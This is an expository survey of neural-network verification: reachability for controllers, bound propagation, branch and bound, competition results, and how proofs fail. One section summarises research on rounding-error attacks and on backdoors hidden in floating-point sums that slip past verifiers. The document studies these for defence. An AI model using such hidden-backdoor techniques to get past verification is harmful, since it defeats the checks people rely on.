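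Early verifiers of neural controllers chained separate tools in this way. Zhang, Ruan and Xu explain in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) that the result becomes loose after a few control steps even if each tool is accurate on its own part. Newer tools bound the command by functions of the state instead of by two numbers. In the example, such a tool would keep u = −x/2, and its enclosure would shrink as it should.

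Zhang and colleagues' tool, DeepNNC, treats the whole loop as a single function from the starting state to the final state. It combines simulations with a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the final state can change as the start changes. Suppose moving a car's start by one metre changes its final distance from the car ahead by at most three metres, and simulations from 10 and 11 metres end with gaps of 42 and 43 metres. Then no start between them can end with a gap below 41 metres. DeepNNC adds simulations where the bound is lowest until it is tight enough. In their tests, it ran on average 37 to 768 times as fast as three tools based on Taylor models. However, DeepNNC estimates the Lipschitz constant, and too low an estimate would make the bound unsound.

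### What the tools could prove in 2026

Every year, developers of reachability tools run them on shared problems in ARCH-COMP, a "friendly competition". *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for neural network controllers. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, some of which have several variants. The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. In the table, "Falsified" means that the tool found a violation.

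| Tool | Verified | Falsified | Unknown | Variants reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 | 23 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 | 22 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 | 17 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

These totals can't be used to rank the tools, because the teams reported on different variants. JuliaReach's total, for instance, omits a navigation controller that it could not verify. Whenever two of CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach reached a verdict on the same variant, they agreed. But immrax found a violation in the single pendulum benchmark, which the other three tools verified. The results differ because immrax analyzed a different system, in which the network updates its command continuously instead of at intervals. The report is inconsistent about the attitude control benchmark, which immrax falsified according to the table but verified according to the text.

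The tools differed most on a quadrotor with 12 state variables. CORA verified it in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach needed almost an hour and split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a starting set a hundred times narrower in each of six dimensions. On one double pendulum controller, however, CORA returned "unknown" and the other two succeeded.

In the spacecraft docking benchmark, the craft must keep its speed below a limit that falls as it approaches its target. CORA's simulations looked stable, but the reachable set it computed grew so large that the verdict was "unknown". Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear speed limit. The margin is also thin. The craft's speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403 at the corner of the starting set where the craft is nearest its target and moving fastest, so an enclosure that is 2% too large overlaps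 the forbidden region. JuliaReach also failed on the full starting set, but it proved the property when the range of starting velocities was halved.

How a controller was trained can matter more for verification than the choice of tool. The navigation benchmark has two controllers that steer a robot around an obstacle to a goal. The developers trained one with standard reinforcement learning, which updates the network on individual states, and the other on whole sets of states at a time. CORA verified the set-trained controller in 2.3 seconds and the standard one in 412 seconds, after repeatedly splitting the starting set. Both controllers are safe under the benchmark's conditions, so the extra time reflects how hard the standard one is to analyse.

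Some of the "verified" entries cover less than the original problem. In CartPole, a cart has to balance a pole, and the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in a ten-second run. CORA verified CartPole only after shrinking the starting set to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves under 3% of the original volume.

One aircraft collision benchmark requires the aircraft to stay clear of each other whichever permitted acceleration the pilot chooses. Some tools cannot handle all the choices together, so the organisers allow two simplified versions. In one, the pilot always picks the middle value, and in the other, the pilot always picks the value that brings the aircraft closer together. For an aircraft that starts by descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA verified the first version and found a violation in the second. The proof for the first version is sound,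 but that version under-approximates the original problem because it leaves out the pilot's other permitted choices.

CORA looks for violations by simulating random runs, then checks any it finds with set-based analysis. The check is needed because simulators round numbers and replace continuous motion with short jumps, so a simulated run may just touch the forbidden region when the exact trajectory stays clear of it. The set-based analysis encloses the exact trajectory from the same starting point in a thin tube. If the whole tube is inside the forbidden region at some moment, the trajectory is too, and the violation is real. The check is fast, and CORA took under seven seconds for each violation it reported. JuliaReach also validates its violations with sets.

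### Which starting states are safe?

CORA's CartPole result identifies a set of starting states from which the controller certainly works. Other safe starting states may exist, so the set is an under-approximation, or inner approximation, of all the safe ones. Guaranteeing that a set of starting states is safe requires this kind of approximation. Every starting state is either safe or able to lead to danger, so under-approximating the safe states over-approximates the dangerous ones.

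A car that travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. At 30 metres from a wall, it has not crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) uses the standard terms for this distinction. The failure set contains the states in which the system has already failed, and the backward reachable tube contains those from which failure is inevitable. A cautious estimate might count the car as safe only beyond 50 metres, which excludes some safe states. If the threshold were 35 metres instead, some states from which a crash is inevitable would be counted as safe.

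Engineers can compute such sets by working backwards from the dangerous states. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022) does this for neural controllers and uses different approximations for obstacles and goals. Suppose a robot at position x moves forward by a distance the network chooses, and a verifier has shown only that this distance is between 1 and 2 metres. The target region runs from 10 to 12 metres.

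- Some permitted move leads into the target from any x in [8, 11]. This over-approximates the positions from which the robot enters the target, so if the target is an obstacle, the robot should stay out of [8, 11].
- Every permitted move leads into the target from any x in [9, 10]. This under-approximates the same positions, so if the target is a charging station, the robot can rely on reaching it from [9, 10].

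If the target were only half a metre long, the under-approximation would be empty, as it was in the bug-finding analyses in the previous section. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) recommends splitting the region into pieces when this happens.

Backward analysis can also show that a system is safe when forward analysis can't. Rober and colleagues describe a robot that passes an obstacle on either side, depending on exactly where it starts. A forward analysis that uses a single shape without dents has to cover both routes and everything between them, including the obstacle. The backward analysis finds that none of the starting states leads to the obstacle.

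### Hamilton–Jacobi sets

The backward sets above are for one fixed controller, whereas Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds the states from which even the best possible controller cannot guarantee safety. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents this as a game between a controller that steers away from danger and a disturbance that pushes towards it. For two aircraft, the disturbance can represent the other pilot.

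Let g(x) be the distance from danger in state x, zero or negative inside the danger region. The value V(x) is the smallest g that occurs during the period if both players play as well as they can. For the car, V is 10 when the wall is 50 metres away, because full braking leaves 10 metres to spare. The state is safe if V is positive and unsafe otherwise. The controller can also use V to decide how to steer. An estimate of V that is too low causes false alarms, and one that is too high can make an unsafe state look safe.

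Some published theorems were wrong about the borderline, where V is exactly zero. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) corrects them and gives two counterexamples. In the first, an earlier theorem classes a state as unsafe although the controller can always avoid the obstacle. In the second, a theorem implies that the controller can reach a goal although the disturbance can always prevent it. Hirsch and colleagues do not think practitioners need to worry about this immediately.

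V is also hard to compute in practice. The traditional method solves an equation for V on a grid of states, and with 100 grid points per variable, six variables require a trillion points. Researchers therefore train neural networks to estimate V, but standard training penalises overestimates and underestimates equally. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson et al., 2026) tested two such methods on a six-variable problem with two aircraft and found that the estimate was too high in roughly half of all states.

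The paper's own method, ConDR, is designed to err towards caution. By design, its network's estimate can never exceed g, and its main penalty applies unless the estimate stays on the cautious side of the equation by a small margin. On the six-variable problem, ConDR misclassified 0.06% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 1.2% for DeepReach, the standard method. However, it raised false alarms on 0.65% of safe states, compared with 0.3% for DeepReach.

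ConDR also needs a penalty for excessive caution. When Givens and colleagues removed this penalty and the margin in a simpler, three-variable version of the problem, the network classed every state as unsafe. A safety filter based on this network then always overrode the normal controller and steered using a useless estimate. The aircraft collided in 35% of runs, compared with 18% with no filter.

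Even the full method does not guarantee safety. Givens and colleagues started the six-variable aircraft in states that are safe according to the exact solution, so a perfect filter would have prevented every collision. Against a trained adversary, 7.8% of ConDR's runs still ended in a collision, compared with 9.8% for DeepReach and 16% without a filter. They prove that the exact solution of ConDR's modified equation never classifies an unsafe state as safe, but a trained network only approximates that solution. They can correct for the remaining error if they know a bound on it that holds at every state, but random sampling gives a bound that holds only for most states, at a stated confidence.

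*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) proves such a bound across the whole region of interest, which gives both an over-approximation and an under-approximation. If the estimate is guaranteed to be within 0.1 of V, every state with an estimate above 0.1 is safe and every state with an estimate of −0.1 or less is unsafe. Whether the states in between are safe remains unknown.

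## Verifying neural networks: proved bounds and adversarial attacks

At every time step, a reachability tool for a neural controller must determine what the network can output for a given set of inputs. Other tools do this for a network on its own, and researchers have most often used them on image classifiers.

### The local robustness problem

A classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a cat is locally robust at that photograph if the label stays "cat" for every slight change in pixel brightness up to a chosen size.

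Let x₀ be the original picture and ε the largest change allowed to any one number in it. The network computes a score for each label and picks the label with the highest score. The margin m(x) is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label. The classifier is robust at x₀ exactly when

m(x) > 0 for every x that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each coordinate.

Only the smallest margin matters, so *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reduces the problem to finding its sign. A verifier computes a lower bound on the margin, and if that bound is positive, the classifier is robust at x₀. An attacker looks for an allowed x with a negative margin, and finding one proves that the classifier is not robust at x₀.

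A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers. The usual radius of 2/255 lets each number change by up to two brightness steps in either direction, so there are about 10²¹⁴⁷ possible pictures, far too many to test.

### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest verifier applies interval arithmetic to one layer at a time:

1. It starts with a range for each input number.
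2. Each unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum. To bound the sum from below, the verifier uses the lower end of every input with a positive weight and the upper end of every input with a negative weight. For the upper bound it does the reverse.
3. If the unit is a ReLU, the verifier replaces any negative end of the range by 0.
4. It repeats this until it reaches the output.

If W⁺ holds the positive weights, W⁻ the negative ones and b the constants added to each sum, step 2 turns the input bounds l and u into

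lower = W⁺l + W⁻u + b, upper = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

Interval propagation loses precision on the two-hidden-unit network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x in [−1, 1]. The network computes the absolute value of x, so its true range is [0, 1]. Interval propagation bounds each unit by [0, 1] and the sum by [0, 2], because it again ignores that both terms depend on the same x.

The error can grow quickly with depth. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) split a verifier's work between two GPUs. To limit communication between the GPUs, they used intervals in place of tighter bounds for some middle layers. In a network with two layers of 256 units, the results matched the original verifier's almost exactly. The bounds for deeper networks were still true, but they were looser by up to 5.6 with four layers and by up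 to 792 with six.

### Linear relaxation

A tighter method bounds each unit by straight lines instead of two numbers. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Then

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope λ from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Together with the lower lines for λ = 0 and λ = 1, it forms a triangle around the graph. The verifier CROWN picks one lower line for each unit and works backwards from the output, substituting one layer's lines into the next, until it has bounds that are linear functions of the original input.

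In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these two bounds, x cancels, leaving an upper bound of 1.

The lower bound depends on the two slopes, λ₁ and λ₂. It is (λ₁ − λ₂)x, which can be as low as −|λ₁ − λ₂|. Equal slopes give the exact bound, 0, but slopes of 1 and 0 give −1. A refinement called α-CROWN therefore adjusts the slopes of all units by gradient ascent, much as one trains a network. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid bound, so a bad choice can't lead the verifier to a false proof, though it may leave a true property unproved.

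Even with the best slopes, the upper bound is sometimes higher than the true maximum. Subtracting 2ReLU(x − 0.5) and 2ReLU(−x − 0.5) from y gives a function whose graph looks like the letter M, with peaks of 0.5 at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. The linear relaxation still gives an upper bound of 1. At x = 0, for instance, the upper lines for the first two units add up to 1, and the two subtracted units are both 0. If the safety limit is 0.6, the verdict is "unknown", even though the function never exceeds the limit.

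### Branch and bound

To close such gaps, a complete verifier splits the problem:

1. It computes bounds for the whole input region, and stops if they prove the property.
2. Otherwise it picks a unit whose input can be positive or negative and creates two subproblems, one in which the unit is on (its input is at least 0) and one in which it is off. It can also cut the range of an input number.
3. It computes new bounds for each subproblem and discards those in which the property now holds.
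4. It keeps splitting the rest until none remain, it finds a counterexample, or time runs out.

In the first example, splitting on the sign of x gives y = x on one side and y = −x on the other. Both branches are exact, and even interval propagation now returns [0, 1]. In the M-shaped example, the function for x ≥ 0 is x − 2ReLU(x − 0.5). Bounding the remaining ReLU from below with a line of slope 1/2 gives the upper bound x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, which is the function's true maximum. The other half is the mirror image, so two branches are enough to prove that the function stays below 0.6.

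Each further split can double the number of subproblems, so a network with many undecided units can run past any time limit. The verifier α,β-CROWN reduces the computation per subproblem by building the "on" and "off" conditions into the bound calculation through extra adjustable numbers (the β in its name), instead of solving a separate linear program for each branch. It also bounds thousands of branches at once on a GPU, which makes memory a limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that when it runs this way, the adjustable slopes take up more GPU memory than the network's weights.

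### Attacks, and what they miss

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random allowed input and computes the gradient, which measures how each input number affects the margin. It then moves every number a small step in the direction that lowers the margin, and resets any number that has left the allowed range to the nearest edge. After perhaps a hundred steps, it restarts from another random input. Every misclassified input it finds is real, so the attack under-approximates the network's behaviour.

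A gradient-based attack can easily miss a violation. Suppose a network is a single unit, ReLU(10x − 9), with x in [−1, 1], and any output above 0.5 is a violation. The unit outputs 0 until x reaches 0.9 and then climbs to 1. The gradient is zero on 95% of the input range, so an attack that starts there never moves. There is about a 36% chance that twenty random starts all fail. Interval propagation returns [0, 1], and because the upper bound exceeds 0.5, it flags a possible violation.

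For a whole test set, the two kinds of method give this chain:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness. True robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and for which it is robust. Accuracy under attack is the share that it labels correctly and for which an attack finds no adversarial example. Certified accuracy is at most true robust accuracy if the verifier is sound, and true robust accuracy is at most accuracy under attack because no attack can succeed where the network is robust. A better verifier raises certified accuracy and a stronger attack lowers accuracy under attack, although the network stays the same. A paper that gives only accuracy under attack may therefore make a network look more robust than it is.

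PGD finds one output at a time, but some methods find a whole region of outputs that the network can produce. *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models* (Kopetzki and Günnemann, 2020) uses zonotopes to build both an over-approximation and an under-approximation of a ReLU network's output set. Liang and colleagues (2024) presented UR4NNV as the first framework to focus on verifying networks by under-approximation. UR4NNV describes a set by its corners. When the set straddles the point where a unit switches on, UR4NNV keeps one side, chosen at random. It replaces each corner on the discarded side with a point where a line from that corner to a kept corner crosses the switching point, so the new set lies inside the old one.

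Liang and colleagues tested the tool on ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, so each input box has 32 corners. The box of allowed images around a CIFAR-10 photograph has 2³⁰⁷² corners, so listing them is impractical unless only a few pixels may change.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids bounding the layers at all. It builds a new classifier, which adds random noise to many copies of a picture, has the original network label each copy, and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a share p of the noisy copies, more than half, would receive the winning label. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed classifier then gives the same label to every picture within Euclidean distance

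R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. The theorem holds because the noise distributions around two nearby pictures overlap heavily, which limits how much the vote can differ between them.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies get the label "cat". With 99.9% confidence, the true share is above 90%, so R is at least 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. A CIFAR-10 picture that differs from the original by at most 2/255 in each coordinate is at most 0.44 away, so the guarantee covers all such pictures.

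Because p is estimated from a sample, the guarantee has a small chance of being false. It also doesn't cover the original network, which may still mislabel a picture inside the radius. To get the guarantee, an operator has to deploy the noisy vote and run the network many times for each picture. But the method needs only the network's outputs, so it works for networks far too large for branch and bound.

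### VNN-COMP 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition that compares neural network verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the rules and results of the latest edition. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong verdict. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network. They cannot check a "safe" verdict this way, but they hope to require checkable proofs eventually.

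Thirteen tools took part, and the main track had 3,373 instances across 24 benchmarks. The previous year's edition had seven tools and 16 main-track benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The table gives results for the four highest-scoring tools and for SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline.

| Tool | Proved | Falsified | Total |
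|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |

α,β-CROWN won, as it has every year since 2021. Vibecheck came a close second, although its two developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

SuperSimple runs a PGD attack and then tries linear relaxation without splitting. It falsified 85% as many instances as the winner but proved only 27% as many. It ran without a GPU, which explains some of the difference. Even so, the figures suggest that a simple attack finds most known violations in these benchmarks, while most proofs need branch and bound. The figures may overstate the attack's success, because the results don't count violations that every tool misses. One benchmark, SoundnessBench, includes deliberately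 planted violations that PGD has trouble finding.

Another entrant, SobolBox, searches for extreme outputs by sampling and optimisation, and reports "safe" if the extremes it finds stay within the limits. Inferring safety from an under-approximation is invalid, and SobolBox's developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

The winner settled 94% of the instances, but that figure depends on which instances people submitted. The CIFAR-100 benchmark, for example, excluded pictures that plain CROWN could already verify, and α,β-CROWN settled 160 of its 200 instances. On ACAS Xu, three tools settled all 186 instances within about two minutes each. When researchers first verified those networks, some instances took days and others never finished.

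### Reading certified accuracy as a bracket

One of the new benchmarks, Challenging Certified Training, draws on six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen trained to be easy to verify. He first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. For the standard-width CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255, the tool certified 66.04% of the images and timed out on 6.58%.

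The network's true robust accuracy is between 66.04%, if it is robust at none of the pictures that timed out, and 72.62%, if it is robust at all of them. The upper figure rests on the assumption that every other uncertified picture was either misclassified by the network or had a counterexample found by the verifier. Kaulen's figures do not list the counterexamples, so all the upper ends in the table depend on this assumption.

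| Network and radius | Standard accuracy | Certified | Timed out | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
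| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

At radius 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the standard network's, but this doesn't show that the wide network is less robust. Its bracket contains the standard network's entire bracket, so it may be more robust and only harder to verify. Settling the question would take more computation, and the runs that timed out on the six networks have already used about 35 days of computation.

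### Certified training and its price

Training normally minimises a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly on the training examples. Training for robustness would ideally minimise the worst loss that any allowed change to an example can cause, but computing that exactly is as hard as verification. Adversarial training under-approximates the worst loss by running PGD on each example. Certified training over-approximates it, usually with interval bounds, so the network learns weights for which a fast verifier can prove robustness.

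Kaulen trained the six classifiers with a method called MTL-IBP, which mixes the two:

loss = α × (loss from interval bounds) + (1 − α) × (loss under attack)

Another leading method, SABR, uses an attack to choose a smaller box inside the allowed region and propagates only that box through the network, using interval arithmetic. The resulting loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss over the full region. This doesn't weaken the final guarantee, because a sound verifier checks the trained network separately.

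According to Kaulen and colleagues, training methods based on interval bounds currently give the best results, even though these bounds are the loosest.

Certified training reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. Good classifiers with ordinary training have exceeded 95% on CIFAR-10 for years. The standard-width network in the table reaches 83.54% at radius 2/255, and the one trained for radius 8/255 reaches 57.19%. Some of the gap may come from the architecture, since these are modest convolutional networks. The 8/255 network also has robustness proofs for only 35% of unaltered pictures.

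Changing α and other training settings shifts the balance, so comparing two methods at one setting each can mislead. Kaulen and his co-authors used an automated search to find each method's best trade-offs. Their results often beat the published ones, which suggests that earlier researchers had tuned the methods poorly. They also found that the field had progressed less in recent years than reported, especially at larger radii. SABR generally did best where standard accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees.

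### How far verification reaches in 2026

The largest network in VNN-COMP 2026 was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But parameter count is a poor guide to how hard an instance is to verify, because the number of inputs that can change also matters. Some VGG-16 instances let only one pixel change, while others let all 150,528 input values change. Another benchmark includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs.

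Many of the properties in the competition don't involve image labels. For example, tools had to prove numerical inequalities showing that a collision-avoidance network gives suitable advice throughout a range of aircraft positions, that a power-grid model's predictions nearly satisfy physical constraints, or that a controller keeps a drone stable.

The benchmark closest to chatbot safety is safeNLP, which supplies almost a third of the main-track instances. Some of them test whether a small network detects that a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns the user's sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which the network, with about 4,000 parameters, then classifies. The designers generated paraphrases of each sentence and drew the smallest box containing their lists of numbers. The verifier has to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly.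 The proof does not cover the language model, and paraphrases the designers did not generate may fall outside the box.

Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, are harder to verify than simple ReLU networks. Their attention layers multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, and a plane fits a product badly. If q and k each lie between −1 and 1, qk is never more than 1 + q − k, but at q = 1 and k = −1 that plane gives 3 while the product is −1. Another upper bound, 1 − q + k, is exact at that point but gives 3 at q = −1 and k = 1, where the product is again −1. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) blend the two planes and adjust the blend as α-CROWN adjusts its slopes. In six-layer transformers, their method certified changes up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method could.

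Their models had one to six layers and classified reviews as positive or negative, and each test changed one word. They write that transformer verification is "at a very early stage". The two image transformers in VNN-COMP are even smaller, with two and three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters each.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports bounds for all of GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model from 2019. The bounds rely partly on an error estimate from samples, which the researchers double for safety. A bound could still be false if the doubled estimate is too low, though attacks on GPT-2 and a smaller model found no counterexample to the certificates.

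The certificates also cover no sentence except the original. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, and the certified changes to those numbers are only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) makes a model of GPT-2's size easier to verify by replacing one of its mechanisms with a short symbolic program. The paper proves several properties of the modified model for 1,280 prompts, but the proofs do not apply to the original GPT-2.

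Deployed language models are far larger. Kimi K2, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published in 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token. Its total is roughly 8,000 times that of GPT-2 small.

The number of possible prompts is also a problem. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only query a model may have to try almost every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of exactly ten tokens. A verifier that analyses the network's layers can cover many inputs with one bound, so this argument does not rule it out. But the paper's proposed translation from a transformer to a simpler kind of machine so far handles only one layer.

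Even a verifier fast enough for a deployed model would need a precise property to check. "The label stays the same" can be checked by comparing scores, but nobody has a formula for "this answer would help someone make a poison". The verifier would also have to handle answers hundreds of tokens long, where each token becomes part of the input for the next. Developers of deployed language models therefore rely on attacks instead.

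## When a proof does not cover the system that runs

A verifier analyses a mathematical model of a system, such as a network that computes with exact real numbers or an equation for how a drone moves. Let M be the set of everything the model can do, and let O be the verifier's over-approximation of it, so that M ⊆ O. If O contains no violation, the model is safe. But the proof covers the system that runs only if that system's set of behaviours, B, also lies inside O. If the real system does something that the model omits, O may omit it too, as an under-approximation can. The proof can then miss violations, and the verifier's output will not show that it has.

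A proof about a model can still cover the real system if someone can bound the gap between them. If the real output never differs from the model's by more than δ, it is enough to prove that the model's output stays more than δ away from every violation. Engineers can sometimes calculate δ for rounding errors, but they usually can't for a bug in the verifier, a badly written specification or a part of the world that the model leaves out.

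### Rounding and the order of addition

The common 64-bit floating-point format holds 53 binary digits, so just above 2⁵³ it can represent only even whole numbers, and 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. A computer therefore gets 0 if it calculates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right, but 1 if it calculates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1. The same happens in the 32-bit format at 2²⁴.

Each unit of a neural network may add up hundreds of products, and the order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once. On parallel processors, the order can also change between runs. Because the computer rounds as it adds, a different order can give a slightly different sum. One set of weights therefore defines many slightly different functions, and the verifier has usually not analysed any of them.

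Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can use rounding errors to make a verified network misclassify pictures. They took 64 pictures for which MIPVerify, a complete verifier, had certified a small image classifier as robust. They dimmed each picture until the verifier only just certified it, and found the allowed change that brought the network closest to an error. Then they repeatedly changed the pixels by up to 0.0000002 to see whether rounding errors would change the label. They tried this on five standard ways of computing the network's convolutional layers and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Against Winograd, a fast GPU method with larger rounding errors, they succeeded in half of the 64 cases.

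Loose bounds gave some protection. CROWN, the incomplete verifier from the previous section, certified 29 of the 32 original handwritten digits but none of the dimmed ones, which were too close to the limit. However, Jia and Rinard designed a network that misclassified an allowed input under all five methods even though CROWN had certified it. They warn against trying to fix this by proving robustness for changes up to 0.1 and claiming it only up to 0.09999, because an attacker who chooses the weights can magnify the rounding errors.

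Many verifiers round their own calculations carefully, but Szász and colleagues prove that this is not enough. Suppose a unit adds 512 ones, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³. Adding from left to right gives 512, which is the exact answer, and interval arithmetic in that order returns [512, 512]. A machine that starts with 2⁵³ loses each 1 to rounding and gets 0. Szász and colleagues call the interval theoretically sound because it contains the exact sum, but not practically sound because it excludes a result the machine may output. They prove that interval arithmetic can lack practical soundness on any machine that may add in any order, and that the bounds used by CROWN and by zonotope tools have the same flaw.

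To test real verifiers, the researchers hid such sums in a handwritten-digit classifier as backdoor triggers. The network labeled 98.11% of test pictures correctly when the backdoor was inactive and 0.11% when it was active. With the same GPU and software, one version scored 0.11% when it received pictures one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

All ten verifier set-ups detected that backdoor, but six missed a harder one. All ten missed the backdoor based on 512 ones, which would have done no harm in the eight environments the team tried because the backdoor never activated there. All ten also missed a backdoor that activates when the deployed network uses a different number format from the verifier.

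These are planted backdoors, so they matter most to someone who receives a network from a stranger. For ordinary networks, Jia and Rinard's attack is better evidence, but it worked only on images the verifier could only just certify. If the deployed network always adds in one known order with one number format, interval arithmetic that follows the same order and rounding is sound for it, but the operator then can't use hardware or software that reorders the sums. Another option is to restrict weights and activations to coarsely spaced values, so that rounding the result to the nearest allowed value removes the error entirely.

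### Bugs in the verifier

Researchers usually notice a false proof when another tool finds a counterexample, but on the hardest instances no tool finds one. In VNN-COMP 2023, the verifier Marabou returned "safe" for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark, and no other tool could find a violation. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a set of test cases with known answers, to check verifiers for bugs. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify certain chosen inputs but resist attacks everywhere else nearby. They kept an instance only if strong attacks, including PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, failed to find a counterexample. This left 206 instances, each with a planted counterexample, so a verifier that returns "safe" for any of them has a bug.

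Three of the four verifiers tested produced false proofs. The 2023 version of Marabou produced 29. Its developers suspect a fault in how it works with the Gurobi solver, but nobody has found the exact cause. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each produced up to ten, depending on their settings. All of these were on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces patches of numbers with their means. Both tools used a library that assumed the patches neither overlap nor leave gaps, a bug the library's developers have since fixed. Agreement between the two tools would have been poor evidence that either was right, because the shared bug could make both return the same false proof.

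The fourth verifier, PyRAT, produced no false proofs on the 186 instances it could handle. The other 20 involve vision transformers, which the tested version did not support.

At VNN-COMP 2026, the organisers penalised verdicts that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues count 955 of these for Agate, an early-stage tool by a single developer, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. The totals do not separate false proofs from faulty counterexamples. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid, and the numbers fit this explanation. On the safeNLP benchmark, for example, Agate received 661 penalties, close to the 662 real violations that the best tools found. Most of Agate's penalised verdicts were therefore probably right but lacked valid counterexamples. The one penalty for α,β-CROWN came on the SoundnessBench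 instances, which its own team had submitted.

A verifier earns full points for a false proof if nobody can refute it. In 2026 the tool ACT returned "safe" for all 200 instances of the vision transformer benchmark, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123 safe. The benchmark's designers had removed most instances with known adversarial examples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but Marabou's results looked much the same in 2023, so someone should check ACT's proofs before relying on them.

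Rounding also makes it harder to decide what counts as a counterexample. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that were outside the specified limits, as long as they were within a tiny tolerance. For example, the property "x/2 never exceeds 0.5 for x in [0, 1]" is true, so one tool may prove it. Another tool may return x = 1.00001, which is just outside the limit and gives 0.500005. With a tolerance of 0.0001, both answers could count as correct, because the tolerance changes the problem.

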